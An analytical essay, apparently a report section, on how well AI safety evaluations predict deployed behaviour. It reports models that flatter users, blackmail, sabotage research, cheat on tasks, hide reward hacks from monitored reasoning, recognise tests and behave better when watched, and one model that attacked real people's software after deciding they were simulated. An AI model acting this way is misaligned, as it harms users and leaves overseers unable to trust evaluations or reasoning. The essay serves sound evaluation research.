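The previous model's record can't show how a new model's behavior will change, which is what a deployer most needs to know before switching. The rate of lying about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and simulation predicted this almost exactly. For eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

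Nobody knows in advance which behaviors will change. A deployer would have seen only the forecasts, which differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviors. Five of those behaviors moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. More recently, OpenAI has compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which should cancel some of the errors they share. Averaging the simulation with the old record might also help, much as actuaries combine a client's claims with a prior.

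### Whether the model could recognize the simulation

Evaluation awareness could also have distorted the forecasts. To check, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. Most of the conventional ones were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

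"Metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conventional alignment tests. The simulated rate was close to the real one, so evaluation awareness probably wasn't the main reason for the errors in the forecasts.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had shared their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Predictions using WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

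Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked five OpenAI models on each behavior, first by their WildChat rates and then by their real-world rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. This is the study's closest test of whether evaluations can show which model is better, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. The correlation is respectable, but all five models came from the same company.

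The individual forecasts were less accurate, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the actual value. Errors were far larger for six behaviors related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a task is finished. The forecasts would therefore be least useful for the behaviors that may matter most to a company choosing a help-desk agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates test conversations. But agreement between two tests is not evidence that either predicts behavior in real use, and the researchers had no private data from OpenAI's competitors to check the ranking against.

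### Limits of OpenAI's study

The study drew its conversations only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. The results therefore don't cover a help desk that uses the model through the API, with its own instructions and customers. The help desk's operator could run the same kind of simulation on its own past conversations, which would probably be more useful than OpenAI's forecast.

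An agent is harder to simulate because its actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model issue real refunds, for example, could cause the harm the tester wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the outside systems' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulating model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, among other aids, the simulated sessions became hard to distinguish from real ones. A model comparing the two picked the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. The researchers have not yet shown that this method accurately forecasts how a new agent will behave after release.

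Automated graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader misses half of all harassment both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are half what they should be. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and would become less useful if future models reasoned less openly.

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, for the same reason that a small test that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare harms. It still recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations.

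OpenAI was also studying its own method on its own products, with data that nobody else can examine. The researchers deserve credit for registering their hypotheses and publishing corrections that weakened their results. The findings would still be more convincing if another developer, or an auditor with access to private logs, repeated the work.

### Two later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not yet checked the later ones against outcomes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules, before counting the effect of other safeguards. It warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases.

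OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that by July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The card forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, while the April figure for GPT-5.5 was equivalent to 56 per 100,000. But the card found no significant change between the two models in this category, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from changes in measurement.

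The July card also reports a median error of 1.2x. This figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, so it measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behavior. A developer that wants people to trust its forecasts needs to keep using the old measurement long enough to check the forecasts against it.

### Evidence from medical advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study as evidence that benchmarks do not reliably predict real behavior. According to the report's summary, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study is weaker evidence against the reliability of benchmarks than the summary suggests.

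*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of an AI agent that phones patients for tasks such as follow-ups and education. More than 6,000 US nurses and doctors evaluated about 307,000 calls and flagged mistakes. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), clinicians talked to the agent in these tests before its real-world deployment. The share of advice that was correct rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest. The study did not measure whether benchmark scores, or its own results, predicted what happened to patients later.

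The evidence is not independent either, because Bhimani, who announced the results (2025), is chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent. He presented them as support for letting over 95% of patient calls run without human involvement. Hundreds of thousands of calls with clinicians are much better evidence than a medical exam, but clinicians may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do.

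*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a smaller independent study, tested that kind of difference directly by asking 1,298 people to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do. Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but people using them did not make better decisions than people who used web searches or their own judgment. Neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

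Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that they received a mix of good and bad advice. So a patient can get the wrong answer even from a model with excellent knowledge. The participants were acting out scenarios, so the study did not measure behavior after release. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but only tests with real people would show whether they are.

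### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that automated evaluations of the update generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

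None of the release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Running more of the same tests would not have helped. The user trial included ordinary people, but it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI had also started using those ratings to train the model, so the trial partly measured whether the training had worked.

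Deployment simulation might have caught the problem, because it includes a search for misbehavior that nobody has thought to measure. There is little evidence that this search works, though. The researchers ran it retrospectively and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this was the only new misbehavior they identified in the releases they studied.

OpenAI now tracks emotional reliance, a related problem in which a model encourages people to depend on it too much. For GPT-5.4, the estimates from the previous model's record and from the simulation were both less than half the actual rate.

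## What happens to a result when the model changes or is trained for the test

OpenAI's forecasts concerned particular models in one product. A deployer usually runs a slightly different system, and the difference tends to grow after the contract is signed. The vendor updates the model or the software around it, the deployer adds instructions and tools, and new customers bring new requests. The developer is also training the next model, sometimes on problems much like the ones in the test.

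### Changes after the test

Vendors can change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same 100 sensitive questions in March and June 2023. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. A buyer who chose GPT-3.5 in March because it was the more cautious model would have had the less cautious one by June.

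The name on a product may not identify the model that answers. When requests to Claude Fable 5 triggered Anthropic's safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned to the market in July, although its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, had not changed.

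The substitution affects safety as well. Paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes running the standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards and open only to vetted customers. Those results are probably a cautious guide to Fable 5.1's answers, but they don't cover answers from the fallback model.

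Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on topics unrelated to the new training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Few deployers would think to test for such answers after training a model to write code.

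Even a deployer's trivial-seeming instructions can change how a model behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. The researchers think safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Companies often rename the assistants they deploy, so a help desk that calls its agent "Sam" may not get quite the behavior Anthropic tested.

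Giving a model tools can expose problems that conversation does not. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this was enough when people mostly used models for chat. But Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three scenarios where it could act on its own (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

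An assistant's memory of its user can also change its answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Giving a model a stored profile of the user generally made it more inclined to agree with that user, with an increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluation that starts every conversation without any memory of the user would not detect this effect.

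Users may phrase requests differently from testers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2-7B complied with harmful requests 30 percentage points more often when they added a sentence saying that the situation was hypothetical. A shift in how users phrase requests could have the same effect.

Most changes to a system probably do little, but the risk accumulates. Suppose a vendor changes a system every two weeks, and each change has an independent 5% chance of seriously altering its safety. The chance that the old result still applies after a year is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. If the system were tested every three months, the chance that the latest result still applies would be about 74% just before the next test.

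### Picking the best of several results

Even if nothing changes after the test, a model may do worse than its published score because the developer chose it for that score. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all with a true harm rate of 1%, and tests each on 520 prompts. A typical variant gives about five harmful answers, but by luck some give two and others eight. If the variants' results are independent, the best one can expect

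lowest count = P(X ≥ 1)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 2)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 3)¹⁰ + … ≈ 2.05

where X is one variant's number of harmful answers, and each term is the chance that all ten variants reach that number. The developer can then report a harm rate of about 0.39% for a model whose true rate is 1%.

There is also a 5% chance that at least one of the ten variants has a clean result. A reader who knows that a clean result is the best of ten should therefore raise the upper bound from 0.57%, the figure given by the rule of three, to about 1.0%. With 100 variants, the chance of at least one clean result would be 42%.

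The developer could detect the exaggeration by testing the winner on 520 new prompts, where it should give about five harmful answers. Five-star funds disappoint buyers for the same reason, regression to the mean. The effect is usually smaller than in the example because some variants really are safer, and because variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores differ less by chance.

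Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this kind of selection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In the harm-rate example, the best of 27 identical models would show a rate of about 0.25%, a quarter of the truth. (Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, so the study is evidence about selective reporting and not about safety.)

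Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that reached second place on the leaderboard, and the released version ranked 32nd when the Arena later added it. The Arena's operators said they would update their policies. They disputed parts of the study and replied that they publish scores only for models the public can use. This defense is reasonable if the ranking gives enough weight to new votes on a released model, because those votes reduce the advantage of having picked a lucky variant.

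Some testers have since become more open about which system they scored. Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included the fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, so readers could see how much the scores depended on that choice. But neither set includes the number of variants a developer tried and discarded, which readers would need to correct a safety score for selection.

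Developers have many chances to select among versions of a model using safety test results. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Early testing is a good way to catch problems, but a developer that uses the results to decide which saved version to release should test that version again on new cases before publishing a score.

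### Training on cases like the test

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the Arena, and its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Unlike picking a lucky variant, training changes the model, but the change may not affect anything besides the score.

In safety, the best evidence on this comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, so they generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in them. They also tried training on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

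| Training data | Approximate amount (tokens) | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on these scenarios alone, but the model trained to give advice did better overall on a broader automated audit. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

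Something similar happened with Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on the artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. Comparing blackmail rates would have misled a buyer about how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in those situations.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehavior fell only to 19%. In a separate experiment, training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement also lasted through later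 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

Training directly on a test is sometimes sensible. If a developer finds a jailbreak and trains the model to resist it, the test and the problem are nearly the same thing, and a lower score means the developer has fixed most of it. Kutasov and colleagues make this exception themselves. A test for blackmail in a made-up office is different because testers use it as a sign of how the model might behave in many other situations. After the model has trained on such scenarios, a good score is much weaker evidence about those situations.

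The experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. An outside auditor using cases Anthropic had never seen could provide a stricter check. Still, the results are more believable because they were unfavorable to a method Anthropic had used in two of its own products.

### Training on what the model writes

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached a result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

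By the end of the run, words related to hacking had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking had become 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone tracking only the words would have reported a big improvement. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If hacks overall also became 26% more common, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

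The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused their decline. The cause of the increase in hacking itself is less clear, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

Treating a score as a certificate is risky because the score can improve for opposite reasons. A model that discussed 61% fewer shortcuts might be more honest or less open, and a buyer can't tell which without separately checking the work itself.

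### How often models recognize tests

Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deceptive behavior, was among the first to report that a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sometimes recognized that it was in an alignment test. Later that year, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both tests and real use.

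A model's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human score of 0.92.

Part of this ability is just recognizing prompts that look like tests. Nayan and colleagues tried the chat transcripts on 37 smaller models with public weights, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.71. On a different set of prompts, in which a prompt could look like a benchmark without being one, the best score was 0.62, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance.

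The most capable models have changed quickly since then. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. By June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

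These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only the model's own remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

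Training for a test may also make the test easier to recognize. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on artificial dilemmas like those in its blackmail tests, and both often said they recognized the tests. Anthropic said it withheld Haiku 4.5's full results because it did not trust them to represent behavior in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nobody has shown that the training caused the recognition, and Sonnet 3.7 had noticed tests without such training. But a low blackmail rate is especially hard to interpret when the model has trained on similar dilemmas and recognizes the test.

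### Why recognition weakens a forecast

Suppose a model takes a share a of test cases, and a share b of real conversations, to be tests. Let h₁ be its harm rate when it thinks it is being tested and h₂ its harm rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike,

harm rate in the test − harm rate in use = (a − b) × (h₁ − h₂)

The error is zero if either bracket is zero. A model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested has h₁ = h₂, so its results aren't misleading even if it recognizes every test. Deployment simulation brought the other bracket close to zero for GPT-5.2, which classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

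If a is 96%, only about 21 of 520 test cases show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A clean result on all 520 would then be compatible with an h₂ of up to about 13%, unless there is another reason to think h₁ and h₂ are similar. The test therefore contains very little of the evidence a buyer needs, though the model's recognition of the test doesn't prove that it behaves badly.

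### Whether behavior differs

Researchers have tried to measure the gap between h₁ and h₂ by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior, as one would expect if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking.

The pattern is less consistent in other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened awareness inside several models and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. When Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, the models complied with 18.0% on average. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was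 real lowered it to 12.2%. These models may therefore have become more careful whenever a prompt suggested that the answer mattered.

Only 21 of the study's 140 comparisons between a reworded prompt and the original were statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to this kind of rewording (correlation −0.79). But that was the only significant correlation among the 15 the researchers checked between their experiments, and they conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts safety in use. A developer still has to measure the difference in behavior directly.

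*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on one task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

As a rough illustration, putting 7% and 34% into the formula, with a at 96% and b at 5%, gives a cheating rate of about 8% in the test and about 33% in use. The real gap could be much smaller, because peralice picked the wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work, tried it on one task, and calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work this out. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its excellent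 scores on obvious traps overstate its honesty elsewhere.

A model can also behave worse when it believes its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

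A tester who sees bad behavior in a simulation shouldn't dismiss it just because the model wrote that the people weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. This strengthens the case for taking bad results more seriously than good ones, though some models may still behave worse in obviously fictional scenarios than in real use.

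XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains this. The published results for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, don't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

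METR, an outside reviewer, had the same difficulty with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It answered "Uncertain" to the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure the models' capabilities but ended up revealing something about how they would behave.

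## What validity each use of a result requires

Anthropic's use of cybersecurity evaluations as evidence of how its models behave needs its own justification, even if the evaluations measured hacking skill perfectly.

### Validating a use of a score

Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes an argument-based approach in which people validate a particular interpretation or use of a score, never the test itself. A mathematics exam that works well for placing pupils in classes might be a poor way to choose engineers.

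*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Anyone who relies on a score first states exactly what they want to infer from it, then gathers evidence for that inference. A company that wants a forecast needs evidence for all four steps from a test score to future behavior. A researcher who only wants to know how often Qwen-7B-Chat refuses requests like those in AdvBench can stop after the first step.

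*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that evidence for one use of a result doesn't validate the others. When readers combine a developer's results with their own costs or mix of users, as buyers often do without noticing, they create a new use that needs its own evidence.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose. His objection is reasonable, since a model's harm rate doesn't depend on how much a lawsuit costs. It is clearer to settle what a result predicts before asking whether the prediction is good enough for the decision. But anyone who issues a certificate has to address both questions, because other people will act on the certificate.

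### Four claims

People use clean results to support at least four claims, which need increasingly strong evidence.

A claim that a model behaved a certain way in an evaluation requires only an accurate record and a reliable judge, but even these can be hard to get. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research in which automated judges overestimated attack success rates by a factor of three to four, depending on the model tested.

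The claim "this model is probably safer than that one" is harder to support, partly because judging errors that vary between models can reverse a ranking. If the two harm rates are close, the comparison also requires thousands of prompts per model. The ranking may not hold on another benchmark either. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites work by Gringras, who found that safety results barely generalized from one benchmark to another and that most of the variation came from how particular models did on particular benchmarks.

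Averaging several benchmarks helps only with some decisions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HELM Safety, which combines five benchmarks into one score. The paper accepts this score for ranking models on overall safety, but not for decisions about one component, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A company worried about harassment, for example, needs the harassment results.

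A claim that a model's harm rate will stay below 0.1% for the next year is a forecast. It requires test inputs that resemble next year's, a system that stays the same or gets retested, and some reason to think that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Popular benchmarks do badly on the first requirement. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

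Clean results alone can't support the claim that a rare disaster will not happen. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million clean conversations just to show that a harm occurs no more than once in ten million. The claim needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that something outside the model prevents the harm. For example, a $200 limit on refunds rules out a $50,000 refund whatever the model writes. Kaur recommends that developers say openly when clean results cannot certify safety for some harm, and list what they are relying on instead. Nobody has yet worked out how much weight some of these alternatives deserve, such as expert judgment or studies of a model's internal workings.

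### How much evidence a decision needs

Some decisions can reasonably rest on weak evidence. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release makes sense if

P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the cost of a wrong release gives

odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1 ÷ L

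If a wrong release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, the odds have to fall to 1 to 100, or a chance of about 1%. Suppose that the odds are even before the test, that an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and that an acceptable one has half that rate. A clean result then has to satisfy

(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9995) ≈ 9,204

The table gives the number of independent prompts, all with harmless answers, for other costs and harm rates. It keeps the even starting odds.

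| Cost of a wrong release relative to a needless delay | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for only two of these nine cases. When the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean AdvBench result justifies a release only if L is below about 1.3.

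Some decisions do have an L that low. A company might try a model on a few hundred conversations a day, with staff reading the answers and the old system ready to take over. A wrong choice would do it little harm, and waiting also has drawbacks. A weak predictor is useful here, just as star ratings can help an investor narrow down a list of funds. The trial also soon produces better evidence than the test did. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. L for that decision may be in the hundreds or more, and the same clean result should make almost no difference to it.

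The required number of prompts also depends on the starting odds. If L is 100 and the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, someone who initially puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%, instead of 50%, needs about 4,800 clean answers.

The choice of an "acceptable" model also matters. An L of 100 is an awkward choice for comparing two models when one does only twice as much harm as the other. If the acceptable model is practically harmless, the number of prompts required falls from 9,204 to about 4,600. That is still nearly nine times the size of AdvBench, and the figure holds only if the prompts resemble real use and the model does not behave better in tests.

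### One result sheet, three readers

Suppose a vendor reports that its help-desk agent gave no harmful answers to 10,000 independent requests. The vendor drew the requests at random from past conversations at several client companies and ran the test in March on the version it now sells. The upper bound on the harm rate is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

A deployer with 1.2 million conversations a year could still get up to 360 harmful answers, if its customers ask for much the same things as in the test. If some kinds of request are up to twice as common at its help desk as in the test, the limit is 720. The deployer may conclude that the agent is good enough for a supervised trial. Before going further, it needs to test the agent with its own instructions and tools on its own past conversations. It should also find out how often its current staff or software gives harmful answers, because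 360 might be an improvement.

The insurer wants to predict claims. Even at the upper bound of 360 harmful answers, the expected loss is only $2,880 a year if one harmful answer in 50,000 leads to a $400,000 claim, but it is $28,800 if one in 5,000 does. The sheet doesn't show what share of harmful answers lead to claims. If other vendors took the same test, the insurer can use the results to adjust prices between clients, and credibility weighting will gradually give more influence to each client's own claims. The insurer still needs records that link test results to later claims, and a list of which clients depend on the same underlying model.

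A regulator may conclude that ordinary help-desk requests rarely produce harmful answers from this agent. It can't conclude much about the model behind the agent, which may serve millions of people, some of them malicious, through other products. To judge the model, it needs red-team results, along with the red team's success rates against models known to be dangerous and models known to be acceptable. It also needs evidence about what the model can do, timely reports of incidents, and the power to withdraw the model if the evidence proves wrong.

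The three readers would also react differently to a single failure. One harmful answer in 10,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.05%, which hardly affects the case for a supervised trial. But if that answer contained working instructions for making a pathogen, a regulator would have good reason to block the model.

### Prediction evaluations

One way to earn more trust in forecasts is to test the forecasters. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer predicts test results before anyone runs the tests.

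In Chan's example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model and has submitted its own test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind, perhaps with more varied inputs. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run these tests and gives them a detailed description of each one. The staff predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed for each test, and the regulator compares their predictions with the results.

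A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its model's behavior generalizes. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve.

Chan objects that the developer could run more tests and skip the predictions. Good results from those tests might justify a release even if some surprised the developer. That seems right for inputs that someone can test. Predictions are more useful for judging how far to trust the developer about inputs that nobody will test before release. They would be less useful if everyone turned out to be equally bad at predicting, since there would be no reason to ask each developer for predictions.

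The regulator also has to prevent cheating. It can limit the developer's time, computing power and access to the model, but limits that are too strict would make good predictions impossible even for a well-understood model. The standard for a good score needs care too, because if a model passes 95% of the tests, someone who always predicts a pass will be right 95% of the time. Chan's suggestion to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, would deal with this.

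Even an excellent score wouldn't show that the developer can predict behavior in real use, because the developer has only predicted one set of tests from another. If the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, the developer could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about real use.

### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

Forecasts of behavior after release avoid that problem. A developer would publish expected rates for a list of harms, commit to a grading method, release the model, and later publish the actual rates. Williams and colleagues recommend putting both the predictions and the later checks in system cards. Their own forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 but were no more accurate overall than using the previous model's rates as the forecast, so a published score should always include that comparison.

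The choice of scoring rule affects what forecasters have reason to say. A common one, the Brier score, is

score = average of (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For an event with a true probability of 30%, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, while a cautious one who says 60% can expect 0.30. Exaggerating the risk therefore makes the score worse.

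The Brier score works poorly for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 replies, a forecast of zero scores almost as well as the correct forecast. The logarithmic loss that Williams and colleagues used is a better choice because it gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the harm occurs even once.

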